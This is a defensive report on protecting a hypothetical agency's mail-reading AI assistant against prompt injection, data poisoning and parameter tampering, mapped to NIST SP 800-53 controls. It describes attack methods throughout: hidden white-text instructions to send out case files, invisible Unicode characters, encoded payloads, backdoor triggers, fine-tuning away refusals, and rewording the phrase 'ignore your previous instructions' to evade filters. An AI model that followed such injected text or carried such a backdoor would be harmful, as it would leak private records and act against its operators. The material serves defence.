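# Defending AI systems against prompt injection, data poisoning and parameter tampering with NIST input-validation and integrity controls

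## The three attacks and the concepts needed to follow them

Prompt injection, data poisoning and parameter tampering are attacks that work on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, coding assistants and programs that read and answer email. A prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters training examples so that the resulting model misbehaves. Parameter tampering is an unauthorised change to the numbers inside a finished model.

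US federal agencies choose safeguards for their computer systems from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes and is now adapting to AI. The catalogue was developed for ordinary software, where a programmer can usually keep a program's instructions separate from the data it processes. Language models do not separate the two, which is a large part of why the adaptation is hard.

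### How a language model works

A language model takes text as input and computes the probability that each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the reply one token at a time. The calculation depends on numbers, often billions of them, called parameters or weights. The probability is written p(next token | preceding text; θ), where θ stands for all the parameters.

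Training sets the parameters, θ. In the first phase, pre-training, the developer starts from random values, runs the model over text, and after each batch adjusts every parameter slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Pre-training needs more text than anyone could read. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025) cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion parameters, and developers commonly collect this much text from across the internet.

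Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions for which people have written good answers. Many developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Further training then pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Some developers keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access. Others release the parameters as an open-weight model, which anyone who downloads it can fine-tune again.

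After training, θ normally stays fixed, so anything specific to the current task has to reach the model as text. This text is called the context, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once.

### An assistant in a government agency

As a hypothetical example, a federal agency runs an assistant that reads incoming e-mail, searches an internal document store and can send replies. To build it, the agency's engineers downloaded an open-weight model, fine-tuned it on several years of past inquiries and staff answers, and installed it on the agency's own servers.

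When an e-mail arrives, ordinary software around the model assembles the context. The context begins with the system prompt, which holds the application designer's standing instructions, such as to draft replies in line with agency policy and never disclose case files. The e-mail comes next, perhaps with a request that an employee has typed. The software also searches the document store for passages related to the e-mail and adds them to the context. A document store used this way is called a retrieval store, and the technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. It lets the agency update the information the model draws on without retraining the model.

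The model outputs only text, so it needs separate program code to act on the world. The system prompt describes a format for requesting an action, such as "search" with a query or "send" with a recipient and a message. When the output matches that format, the code carries out the action, adds the result to the context, and runs the model again. Each such request is a tool call, and a system that repeatedly chooses actions and reads their results this way is an agent.

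The assistant's behaviour depends on the context and on its parameters θ, which depend on the training data. An attacker who can write to any of the three can influence that behaviour.

### The NIST taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2e2025) is a taxonomy of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues treat predictive systems, such as spam filters and image classifiers, separately from generative ones, such as language models. Within each group, they sort attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and give each class an identifier beginning with "NISTAML".

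The numbering follows the attacker's goals: 01 for breaking availability, 02 for violating integrity, 03 for compromising privacy and 04 for enabling misuse. Supply-chain attacks are numbered 05. One technique can serve several goals, so the same identifier appears under several headings. The attacker's capability is more useful for deciding where to put a check, because it shows where the attacker can write.

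| Where the attacker writes | Attack | Identifiers | Ways into the agency assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The context, as the user | Direct prompt injection | NISTAML.018 | An employee's typed request |
| The context, through content the model reads | Indirect prompt injection | NISTAML.015 | An incoming e-mail; a file in the document store |
| The training data | Data poisoning, including targeted and backdoor poisoning | NISTAML.013, .024, .023 | Web text behind the downloaded model; agency records for fine-tuning |
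| The parameters | Model poisoning, the nearest class to parameter tampering | NISTAML.051 (supply chain); .011 and .026 (predictive systems) | The downloaded model; the copy on the agency's servers |

### Writing into the context

The taxonomy defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. The model receives the system prompt, the e-mail and the retrieved passages as one sequence of tokens. Labels can mark where each part begins, and training can make the model favour some parts over others, but nothing in the model's computation guarantees that it will ignore instructions in the e-mail. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text that a visitor enters in a web form runs as a database command.

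In a direct injection, the attacker is the system's main user and types the injected text. In an indirect injection, a third party puts the text somewhere the model will read it, and the main user is often the victim. The indirect kind is the greater threat to the agency because anyone can send it an e-mail. Suppose an e-mail contains an ordinary question about a permit and, in white text on a white background, an instruction to find another applicant's case file and send it to an outside address. If the model complies, it can find and send the file with two tool calls, and an employee who glances at the e-mail will see only the question about the permit.

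Prompt injection can do more than steal information. Researchers have shown that injected text can make a model loop on a slow task, tell it not to use its search function, or make it replace letters with lookalike characters so that later tool calls fail. It can also make the model write false summaries or suppress a source. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a worm, an e-mail that instructs the model in a mail program to send similar e-mails to everyone in the user's contact list. Attackers can encode an injected instruction, or split it so that the first part sends the model to another page that contains the rest.

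Attackers can also inject prompts through the document store. In an attack called Phantom, a single crafted document in the store induced several kinds of misbehaviour. The taxonomy classifies this as indirect prompt injection, although researchers often call it "poisoning" the knowledge base. The taxonomy's classification is the right one for defenders because the attack doesn't change the model's parameters, and once someone deletes the document, the model no longer reads it.

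Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, which is an attempt to get output that the model's developer has forbidden. A prompt injection uses untrusted text to override the application's instructions, for any purpose. The two can overlap, since the injected text may contain a jailbreak. But in the permit e-mail example, the assistant is allowed to search and send, and does both routinely. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore does little to stop an injection that asks for an ordinary action on the attacker's behalf.

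### Writing into the training data

An attacker needs to control only part of the training set to poison a model. Training adjusts the parameters to make the training examples more probable, so the model can learn a pattern that appears consistently in only a small share of them.

Poisoning attacks differ in how much of the model's behaviour they change. Availability poisoning degrades overall performance, which developers can usually notice in their ordinary accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning changes the result for a few inputs chosen by the attacker. Backdoor poisoning ties the misbehaviour to a trigger. Gu and colleagues introduced it in 2017 with BadNets, an attack on image classifiers. They put a small patch on some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. In a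 language model the trigger can be a word or a phrase. Researchers have built triggers that work as a universal jailbreak and others that spoil the model's summaries. Backdoors are hard to find because the model behaves normally unless a tester happens to use the trigger.

Attackers can poison data at every stage of training. Publishers of large datasets often distribute a list of web addresses and leave users to fetch the content, so an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Fine-tuning and human feedback sometimes use contributions from many people, any of whom could be hostile. Vassilev and colleagues note that such attacks may be practical because they require only a relatively small portion of the data.

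The agency is exposed through its records. Its archive includes letters from strangers, and an attacker could have sent one years before the engineers thought of training on the archive. The attacker would control the inquiry but not the answer, which a member of staff wrote. This resembles what the taxonomy calls clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker can shape the examples but not their labels. Clean-label backdoors typically take more poisoned examples than backdoors where the attacker also controls the labels, but it is more realistic to assume that the attacker lacks that control.

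A backdoor attacker must also present the trigger once the model is in use. With an assistant that reads mail, a sender can both poison the training data and present the trigger through the same inbox. Deleting the poisoned record after training does not repair the model, because the record has already changed θ.

### Writing into the parameters

An attacker with access to the finished model can try to modify it directly to give it malicious functions, without poisoning its training data. The taxonomy calls this model poisoning. In the TrojNN attack, researchers analysed a trained network to work out a suitable trigger, then retrained the network on outside data containing that trigger. A person with the same access could instead fine-tune a model to remove its refusals, which the taxonomy lists as fine-tuning circumvention.

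Much of the research on model poisoning concerns federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model and send their updates to a central server. The agency does not use federated learning, but it is exposed through its supply chain, because an attacker can publish a model that already contains a backdoor and wait for people to download it. Fine-tuning the model on the agency's records might not remove the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors remained after a downstream user's fine-tuning, and others in which they remained after additional safety training.

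Parameter tampering and model poisoning overlap but are not the same. Tampering is any unauthorised change to the parameters, whether in storage, in transit or in a running server's memory, such as an intruder overwriting the model file on the agency's disk. The taxonomy's index has no separate entry for that act, and Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to traditional cybersecurity classifications. By contrast, a model whose publisher built in a backdoor reaches the agency exactly as the publisher made it. Comparing the file with the original would reveal the intruder's change but not the publisher's backdoor, so the agency needs to check both the file's history and the model's behaviour.

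### Measuring attacks and defences

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as success (for example, whether the assistant had to send the forbidden message or only draft it) and how many attempts the attacker had. If each injected e-mail has a 2% chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker who sends 100 has a chance of 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, of succeeding at least once.

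A detector should also be judged by its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that it flags. This rate usually rises as the operator makes the detector more sensitive to catch more attacks. When attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can make a detector unusable. Suppose the agency receives 10,000 e-mails a day, ten of which carry injections, and a detector catches nine of the ten with a false positive rate of 1%. It will also flag about 100 harmless e-mails, so the agency will hold up those e-mails and only about one alarm in twelve will be real.

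Both numbers also depend on what the attacker knew. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to beat it. If a filter looks for the phrase "ignore your previous instructions", an adaptive attacker tries other wordings on a copy of the filter until one passes. The taxonomy places adaptive attacks within white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system. At the other extreme, a black-box attacker can at most send queries and look at the answers. Because the agency chose an open-weight model, an attacker can download the same base model and rehearse on it, although the agency's fine-tuned version will differ somewhat. Researchers have also found that some attack strings optimised on one model work on others. Vassilev and colleagues warn that new defences often look very powerful until someone tries a kind of attack their designers did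 not foresee. A low success rate against a fixed list of old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence works.

### Two meanings of "SI"

The executive order of 29 September 2026, whose text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The technologies have not changed. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains that the new term takes over the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence for now, and that only Congress can change that definition. The choice of words is unfortunate because "super intelligence" was already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'*. Researchers generally use it for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, but a NIST document about "SI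 systems" also covers the agency's mail assistant.

NIST followed the order on 20 October by renaming its project to adapt SP 800-53 from "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025). Earlier publications keep their wording, so readers will see both sets of terms, sometimes on the same web page.

In SP 800-53, however, "SI" has long been the code for the System and Information Integrity family of controls. SI-10, for example, is the control on input validation. From here on, "AI" keeps its usual meaning, and "SI" refers only to the control family, not Super Intelligence.

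## What the NIST controls require and how they are being adapted to AI

NIST SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), sorts its controls into 20 families, including access control, personnel security, physical protection and supply-chain risk. The SI family has 102 controls and control enhancements, according to *System and Information Integrity (SI)* from FedRAMP, the federal programme that assesses cloud services for government use.

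An entry in the catalogue starts with the control itself, usually a few lines of instructions. A discussion explains the control and gives examples, and numbered enhancements add requirements. Most controls contain blanks, which the organisation fills in with its own text if they are marked "Assignment", such as a list of inputs or a time limit, or by choosing from a few options if they are marked "Selection".

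The blanks let one catalogue serve both a payroll database and a power station, but they leave much of the difficulty to the organisation. An agency that lists only the fields of its web form under SI-10 has filled in the blank, even if its AI assistant reads thousands of unchecked e-mails a day. Assessors, who follow the companion publication SP 800-53A, check the system against the agency's own entry. Readers can therefore learn little from a claim to have implemented SI-10 unless they also read that entry.

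### Baselines, and who has to use them

An agency first uses the federal standard FIPS 199 to rate how much harm would follow if a system lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. The highest of the three ratings (low, moderate or high) sets the level for the system. Another companion publication, SP 800-53B, lists a baseline for each level, which is a starting set of controls from the catalogue. The agency then tailors the baseline by adding controls, dropping those that don't apply and filling in the values that the controls leave blank. The mail assistant handles case files, so a moderate rating is a reasonable assumption.

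The Federal Information Security Modernization Act makes federal agencies responsible for securing their systems, and a federal standard, FIPS 200, requires them to select controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue. National security systems come under separate rules. Companies that run systems for agencies usually take on the controls through contracts or FedRAMP. Everyone else may use the catalogue voluntarily, and NIST presents the current revision as suitable for organisations of any sector and size.

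### SI-10: checking what comes in

SI-10, Information Input Validation, is a single sentence that requires an organisation to check the validity of inputs that it specifies. NIST explains in the discussion that validity covers both syntax and semantics, including character set, length, numerical range and acceptable values. For example, if a field accepts only numbers from 1 to 100, the system rejects "387", "abc" and "%K%" as invalid.

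SQL injection and similar attacks become possible when a program builds a command or query from an attacker's text without encoding it properly. NIST's remedy is to screen inputs before they reach an interpreter, meaning any component that carries out commands contained in text.

Six enhancements add to SI-10, and three of them bear directly on prompt injection.

SI-10(3), Predictable Behavior, requires the organisation to verify that the system responds to invalid input in a predictable and documented way. A web form can return an error message and wait, but a language model has no equivalent response because it accepts any sequence of tokens and produces some continuation. The organisation can still apply SI-10(3) to the software around the model, for example by documenting that an e-mail with a forbidden attachment type goes to a holding queue and never enters the model's context.

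SI-10(5) restricts inputs to trusted sources, approved formats or both. NIST describes this as applying the idea of permitted software to information, so the organisation lists what to accept rather than what to block. This suits the document store, where the agency can decide who may add files, but it suits the inbox much less well because a public agency has to accept letters from strangers. The agency can restrict the format of those letters, but an attacker can write an injection in an approved format.

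SI-10(6), Injection Prevention, requires organisations to "prevent untrusted data injections." NIST suggests two methods. The first is a parameterised interface, in which a program sends a database a command with a placeholder and sends the user's text separately. The database interprets the command before it inserts the text, so the text cannot change what the command does. The second is output escaping, in which the program adds special characters so that the interpreter treats the text as data. Both work because the interpreter follows fixed rules about where commands begin and end. A language model has no such rules, so putting quotation marks around an e-mail may signal that it is data but does not guarantee that the model will treat it that way.

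SI-10 is in the moderate and high baselines, but its enhancements are not in any baseline. FedRAMP likewise includes SI-10 in its Class C and Class D baselines and the enhancements in none. An agency that implements only the controls in its baseline therefore has no obligation under SI-10(6).

### SI-7: detecting unauthorised change

SI-7, Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity, requires an organisation to use tools that detect unauthorised changes to the software, firmware and information it lists, and to take the actions it has specified when it finds such a change. Because the control covers information as well as software, an organisation can list a parameter file, a system prompt or a set of training records.

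The discussion mentions parity checks, cyclic redundancy checks and cryptographic hashes. The first two catch accidental damage, such as a bit flipped during a download, but an attacker can change a file without changing their results. The agency needs a cryptographic hash to protect against an attacker. The hash function computes a digest, a short value that changes if any bit of the file changes, and nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same digest.

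The eight enhancements that matter most for AI can be grouped by when they apply in a file's life. Two apply before the organisation uses the file. SI-7(15), Code Authentication, requires cryptographic proof of where a software or firmware component came from before anyone installs it. In practice, the publisher signs the file and the organisation checks the signature against a certificate it has approved. SI-7(12), Integrity Verification, requires an integrity check before the software runs.

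While the file is in use, SI-7(1) requires the organisation to check it at startup, at chosen events such as a software installation, at a fixed frequency, or at some combination of these. SI-7(6) requires cryptographic mechanisms for the checks. One of NIST's examples is a digest that the organisation signs with a secret key and verifies with a public one. An intruder who can overwrite the model file may also be able to overwrite a digest stored next to it, but cannot sign the new digest without the secret key.

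The next three enhancements cover what happens after a check fails. SI-7(2) requires automatic notification of named people or roles. SI-7(5) requires an automatic response, and the organisation can choose to shut the system down, restart it or apply another control, such as reversing the change. SI-7(7) requires the organisation to include specified unauthorised changes in its incident response, so that staff track, correct and record each one.

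SI-7(17) calls for runtime application self-protection, which is code inside a running application that checks for attempts to exploit it. NIST contrasts this with a firewall, which inspects only network traffic and lacks the application's context. The protective code can monitor the application's inputs, block dangerous ones, end a session or only raise a warning. This is the part of SI-7 closest to SI-10, and it suits an agent because the code that carries out tool calls can identify which user and which e-mail led to each call.

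Open Security Architecture's *SI-07 Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity*, a third-party copy of the control, lists SI-7, SI-7(1) and SI-7(7) in the moderate baseline. The high baseline adds SI-7(2), SI-7(5) and SI-7(15). SI-7(6), SI-7(12) and SI-7(17) are in neither baseline, so a moderate system can meet its baseline without a cryptographic check on its model file.

### The August 2025 revision

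On 27 August 2025, NIST (2025) issued Release 5.2.0 of the catalogue in response to Executive Order 14306 on cybersecurity. The release concerns software updates and patches, not AI. NIST explained that an organisation must balance releasing patches quickly against testing them, since a delayed patch gives attackers more time and a hasty one can break something. The release adds three items, including SI-2(7), which requires an organisation to find the root cause of a failure and act on it. NIST did not change the baselines.

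SI-7(12) was the only existing control whose requirement NIST revised. The old text applied to "user-installed software". The new text applies to whatever software the organisation lists, according to myctrl.tools' *SI-7(12) Integrity Verification*. In the new discussion, NIST also asks organisations to make sure that software and updates come from authorised sources. Open Security Architecture has the same new requirement, but FedRAMP's copy, labelled 5.2.0, still has the old one, so an agency should take the text from NIST's own online catalogue.

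The change is useful for the mail assistant because engineers, not users, installed its model. But SI-7(12) still covers only software, and SI-7(15) covers only software and firmware. A parameter file is mostly numbers, so an agency could reasonably classify it as information. If it does, SI-7 itself and SI-7(6) still apply to the file, but SI-7(12) and SI-7(15) do not. The agency can avoid this problem by naming the file in the blanks of SI-7, SI-7(12) and SI-7(15).

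### SI-4: watching the system run

SI-4, System Monitoring, requires an organisation to watch for attacks, signs of possible attacks and unauthorised connections. It must analyse what it detects, adjust the level of monitoring as risks change and pass the results to the people it names. It must also obtain a legal opinion on the monitoring, which matters for an assistant whose logs will contain private letters from the public.

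SI-4 has 25 numbered enhancements, some of which NIST has withdrawn or merged into other controls. SI-4(2) requires automated tools that analyse events in near real time. SI-4(4) covers unusual inbound and outbound traffic, including unauthorised export of information. SI-4(7) requires the least disruptive action that will end a suspicious event, which can be asking a person to decide. Under SI-4(13), the organisation profiles normal traffic and uses the results to tune its monitoring, which can reduce false alarms and missed attacks. Unlike SI-10 and SI-7, SI-4 belongs to all three baselines.

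### The assumptions behind the controls

SI-10 depends on an organisation being able to define valid input in advance. This is possible for a field that accepts 1 to 100, and for an e-mail's size, character set and attachment types, but not for the e-mail's meaning. Suppose an agency receives an e-mail asking it to send a case file to an outside address. The request is legitimate if the applicant wrote it and the address belongs to her lawyer, but the same words from a stranger are an attack. A rule that checks only the text cannot distinguish the two cases, because whether the request is acceptable depends on who sent it and what they are entitled to.

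SI-10 covers semantic checks as well as syntactic ones, so an agency can list a detector that judges the meaning of an e-mail as its way of meeting the control. But NIST's examples of semantics are ranges and permitted values, which a program can test with certainty. A detector that estimates whether an e-mail contains an injection gives a probability, so it will produce some false alarms and misses. An agency that uses one shouldn't expect the guarantee it gets from checking a number field.

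The assumption holds much better later, when the model writes a tool call and its output becomes an input to ordinary code. A tool call has a fixed format with a few fields, and the agency can state which values it will accept in each. For example, it might require the recipient of a "send" call to be a party to the case the e-mail concerns. SI-10 fits this input almost as well as it fits the field that accepts 1 to 100.

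SI-7 instead treats integrity as the absence of unauthorised change. Its tools compare a file with an approved version and report any difference, but they do not check whether the approved version was sound. If the agency's engineers fine-tune the model on an archive that contains a poisoned letter, the resulting change to the parameters is authorised, because the engineers are authorised to train the model. The tools then treat the backdoored model as the approved version and report any later change to it. The letter also passes the check, because it is a genuine record of what the agency received.

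Fine-tuning may change nearly every parameter, so engineers have to record a new approved digest each time they do it. If an attacker changes the model before they record the digest, that change is approved along with the rest. SI-7 therefore depends on change control, the process in the Configuration Management family for reviewing and authorising changes.

### The overlay project

NIST adapts the catalogue to a particular technology through an overlay, a selection of controls with changes for one kind of system. An overlay can fill in a control's blanks, modify its wording and add guidance to its discussion. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* justifies applying overlays to AI on the grounds that AI systems run on ordinary IT infrastructure and many organisations already have the staff and processes to implement SP 800-53. NIST offers the overlays as a starting point and does not require organisations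 to use them.

The project began in 2025 as COSAiS and became COSIS in the October 2026 renaming. It has five use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, such as a system that screens loan applications
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents that work together
- security controls for AI developers

The agency's assistant falls under the first and third. Because the engineers fine-tuned the model themselves, parts of the developers' overlay may also apply.

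The method appears in an annotated outline that NIST (2026) issued for a workshop on 14 January 2026. NIST starts with the attacks in its taxonomy and maps each to controls that could counter it. It then identifies the controls that an organisation should already have, assuming it has implemented the moderate baseline. Finally, it tailors the controls to the use case. Each finished entry will record whether the control is in the moderate baseline, which stages of the AI life cycle it applies to, what assumptions apply, how to tailor it and which attack identifiers it addresses. NIST asked reviewers whether the moderate baseline was the right assumption and said it would revisit the question.

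The outline covers only predictive AI. Its two examples are a system that predicts when machinery will need maintenance and one that screens job applicants' résumés and is updated with the results of interviews and hiring. Like the mail assistant, the résumé system takes input written by strangers, and some of that input may later become training data.

Eleven controls and enhancements have full entries in the outline. Two are from the SI family, and neither is part of SI-10 or SI-7.

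The first is SI-3(8), Detect Unauthorized Commands. In the catalogue, this enhancement concerns commands sent to the kernel, the core of an operating system. The outline extends it to data that enters a model, and recommends parsing the data for system-level commands, much as defenders look for SQL injection. It sensibly adds that even harmless attempts are worth recording, because an attacker can learn from the system's response and refine the next attack. Such parsing would catch a shell command pasted into a résumé, but not the instruction injected into the permit e-mail, because that instruction is an ordinary English sentence. The entry's only attack identifier is NISTAML.026, which refers to a form of model poisoning and fits poorly with guidance about commands in incoming data.

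The second is SI-4(2), on automated real-time analysis. The outline calls for tools that track all interactions with the training data and algorithms, and all activity around the deployed model. The tools should detect attempts at poisoning and at evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that the model produces a wrong output. They should also detect activity outside established limits, which may be an attempt to extract information about the model. The outline gives no methods or thresholds. The only taxonomy identifier it lists for this control is NISTAML.031, from the privacy group, although the guidance mentions poisoning and evasion first.

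NIST lists SI-7, SI-7(5), SI-10, SI-10(3) and SI-10(5) only by name, among further controls it proposes to include. The moderate baseline already contains SI-7 and SI-10 but not the three enhancements, so the overlay would add those to a moderate system's usual controls. The list omits SI-10(6), the enhancement on injection, as well as SI-7(6), SI-7(12) and SI-7(15). NIST may still add them, since it says the list is incomplete and invited proposals even for controls that are not in its catalogue.

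Some of the outline's most useful guidance on poisoning and tampering comes from other control families. The outline recommends under AC-6 (Least Privilege) that each training pipeline and model service have its own identity, with access only to the datasets and model files it needs. This limits who can write to the training data and parameters. Under CM-2 (Baseline Configuration), it adds model settings and data pipelines to the record of approved configurations. SA-15(1), on quality metrics, comes closest to filling the gap in SI-7 because the metrics can include resilience to known kinds of attack, which tests the model's behaviour in a way that comparing digests cannot. NIST does not expect organisations to deploy a model that falls short of these metrics.

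### Plans and publications

NIST planned to publish the overlays as a series of interagency reports. NISTIR 8605 would explain the method, 8605A would cover predictive AI, 8605B generative AI, 8605C developers and 8605D both kinds of agent system. NIST first hoped to issue a public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The January outline moved the target for drafts of 8605 and 8605A to the third quarter of that fiscal year, April to June 2026. Drafts of the other volumes would follow through 2026 and 2027, and NIST would complete the series in 2027 if resources allowed.

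At the end of May 2026, the publications list in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* contained only the attack taxonomy. On 2 December, NIST's main page for the project still showed the January outline as the newest draft. The project thus appears to have missed its second target as well as its first. NIST has not released even an outline of 8605B or 8605D, the volumes that matter most for the agency.

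Two other NIST documents also address AI security. SP 800-218A sets out secure development practices for generative AI and powerful general-purpose models. It identifies the model files and other artefacts that are critical for security, along with good practices for protecting them. NIST has said that mapping these practices to SP 800-53 would help developers, but that doing so depends on resources. The draft Cyber AI Profile, NIST IR 8596, applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The Framework lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve, so an agency could use the profile to set priorities but would still need the safeguards in SP 800-53 to act on them.

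Other organisations have published their own mappings between attacks, laws and controls. Open Security Architecture links SI-7 to 207 techniques in ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods from the research organisation MITRE. It also links SI-7 to Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act, which deals with the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. These mappings are their makers' proposals, and NIST warns against assuming that two requirements are equivalent because a table connects them. For example, Article 15(5) covers attempts to manipulate training data, but SI-7 cannot detect a training record that was malicious when it arrived.

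### Filling in the blanks for the agency assistant

Until the generative and agent overlays appear, the agency has to write its own entries. The table gives one plausible set. Because the assistant reads mail from strangers and can send replies, the set includes some enhancements beyond the moderate baseline.

| Control | What the blank asks for | The agency's entry |
|---|---|---|
| SI-10 | Inputs to check | E-mails and attachments; retrieved passages; employees' requests; results of tool calls; tool calls that the model writes; records proposed for fine-tuning |
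| SI-10(5) | Trusted sources and formats | Document store: files added by named staff. E-mail: any sender, but only visible text up to a set length and three attachment types |
| SI-7 | Items to protect | Parameter file; system prompt; tool code; document store; approved fine-tuning records |
| SI-7 | Actions after a change | Block outgoing mail, restore the approved copy and open an incident |
| SI-7(1) | When to check | Each time the model server starts, after every update and once a day |
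| SI-7(2) | Whom to notify | The security team on duty and the official responsible for the assistant |
| SI-7(5) | Automatic response | Shut the assistant down if the parameter file or tool code has changed |
| SI-7(7) | Changes that count as incidents | Any unapproved change to the parameters, system prompt or permitted tools |
| SI-7(12) and SI-7(15) | Software to verify before running and before installing | The model server, its libraries, the tool code and, by explicit decision, the parameter file |
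| SI-7(17) | Protection while running | A check on each tool call against the case and user that led to it |

SI-7(6) has no blank for the agency to fill in. The agency meets it by signing the digests of everything it listed under SI-7 and keeping the signing key off the model server.

Several of these entries have drawbacks. Many legitimate newsletters and automated messages contain hidden text, so banning it will hold up harmless mail. The agency can use SI-10(1) to let authorised staff release a held message, with a record of each release, and SI-10(2) to set a deadline for clearing the queue. But staff who release messages in bulk will let some attacks through.

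The choice under SI-7(5) between restarting the assistant and shutting it down is also awkward. Restarting would not help if the altered file is on the disk, because the server would load it again. Shutting down is safer, but it lets an intruder who can change a single bit of the file take the assistant out of service. The agency can accept that if employees can answer the mail themselves for a day.

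The next table lists these controls alongside the attacks. It describes only the agency's system, and NIST has not published an equivalent for language models.

| Attack | Controls | What the agency checks | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | SI-10 | Length and format of the request; the user's account | The intent of an authorised employee |
| Indirect injection by e-mail | SI-10, SI-10(5), SI-7(17) | Hidden text, attachment types, fields of the resulting tool calls | Plain-language instructions that lead to a permitted but harmful tool call or a false summary |
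| Indirect injection through the document store | SI-10(5), SI-7 | Who added a file, and whether it has changed since | Instructions already in the file when a trusted employee added it |
| Poisoning of the fine-tuning records | SI-10, SI-7 | Format of each record; changes since approval | Records that were malicious when the agency received them |
| Backdoor in the downloaded model, from its publisher or its training data | SI-7(12), SI-7(15) | Whether the file is the one the publisher signed | How the model behaves when someone presents the trigger |
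| Tampering with the stored parameter file | SI-7, SI-7(1), SI-7(5), SI-7(6) | The file's digest against the signed, approved one | Changes made and reversed between two checks |
| Tampering with parameters in memory | SI-4 | Unusual access to the server | The numbers in memory, which may differ from the file on disk |

The agency can reduce the right-hand column through what it writes under SI-4, because monitoring covers the effects of an attack as well as its means. If the assistant reads an e-mail about one permit and then opens another applicant's file, the agency can treat that sequence as suspicious whether the cause was an injected sentence, a poisoned record or an altered parameter. To do this, the agency would list such sequences as a monitoring objective under SI-4 and as an alert condition under SI-4(5), and the software around the model would have to log every tool call together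 with the e-mail that preceded it.

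## Screening incoming text for injected instructions

The agency's entry under SI-10 lists every kind of text that reaches its assistant, including e-mails, retrieved passages and the results of tool calls. Screening is the most direct way to check them. Software examines each text before it enters the model's context, then passes it on, cleans it or holds it back. Some checks cover only the text's form, such as its length or characters. Others estimate whether it contains an instruction aimed at the model. The research organisation RAND recommends both kinds of check in a list of security controls for AI systems, and names prompt injection among the threats each one counters.

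### Checks on form

An e-mail usually arrives as formatted, encoded data, and software has to extract the text for the model. The agency should run most of its checks on the extracted text, exactly as it will enter the model's context. If a later step decodes or reformats that text, the model will receive something different from what was checked.

The file-type check has to come earlier, because it decides which attachments the software opens at all. It should identify the type from the file's contents, since the sender chooses the name. Restricting the types keeps out archives, which contain more files, and formats from which the agency's software can't reliably extract text. Microsoft (2025) warns that an injection can arrive in any kind of input a model accepts, including pictures, audio and video. A filter that examines only text will miss an instruction in a scanned letter. The agency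 can convert scans to text with character recognition, screen the result and withhold the image from the model.

A length limit stops an attacker from burying an instruction in hundreds of pages or packing many differently worded attempts into one message. It does not stop a short injection, because any limit that allows an ordinary letter also allows a one-sentence instruction.

Character-set checks deal with text that people cannot see. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters with no visible form. Some control the direction of writing, and one group, the tag characters, is an invisible copy of the basic Latin alphabet. A model may be able to read a sentence written in tag characters while the employee's screen shows nothing. Software can delete invisible characters with certainty, but deleting all of them damages some legitimate text. Persian spelling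 uses an invisible character inside words, and the emoji for the Scottish flag depends on tag characters. An agency that receives letters in Persian can keep the one character it needs and delete the rest.

Hidden text consists of ordinary characters concealed by formatting, like the white-on-white instruction in the permit e-mail. Extraction discards the colours, so the model receives the hidden sentence with the rest of the message. The agency can pass on only what a reader would see, instead of holding up every message with hidden text. It can do this either by dropping text whose formatting makes it invisible or by comparing the extracted words with those that character recognition finds in an image of the message.

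Files also hold text outside their main body, such as title fields, comments, tracked changes and image descriptions for blind readers. Removing this metadata leaves attackers fewer places to hide instructions, but it can also remove the model's only explanation of what a picture shows.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, recommends two further measures. One is to detect instructions that an attacker has encoded, for example in base64, which rewrites data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The other is to strip web addresses on untrusted domains from incoming text, so that the model never receives an address to which it could send data. This would also remove legitimate links, such as an applicant's link to her architect's drawings.

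Most of these checks are what Microsoft calls deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. If the software deletes all invisible characters, for example, an attacker cannot use them to hide an instruction. But the attacker can still write the instruction in visible text, and Microsoft points out that even a .txt file of plain ASCII characters can carry an injection. The permit e-mail could still work if its author put the instruction in black type near the end of a long letter.

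### Detectors that judge meaning

The crudest way to look for injected instructions is to check the text against a list of forbidden phrases. David C warns against this approach in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), because an attacker can reword a phrase in endless ways. Machine-learning detectors are designed to recognise an injection whatever its wording.

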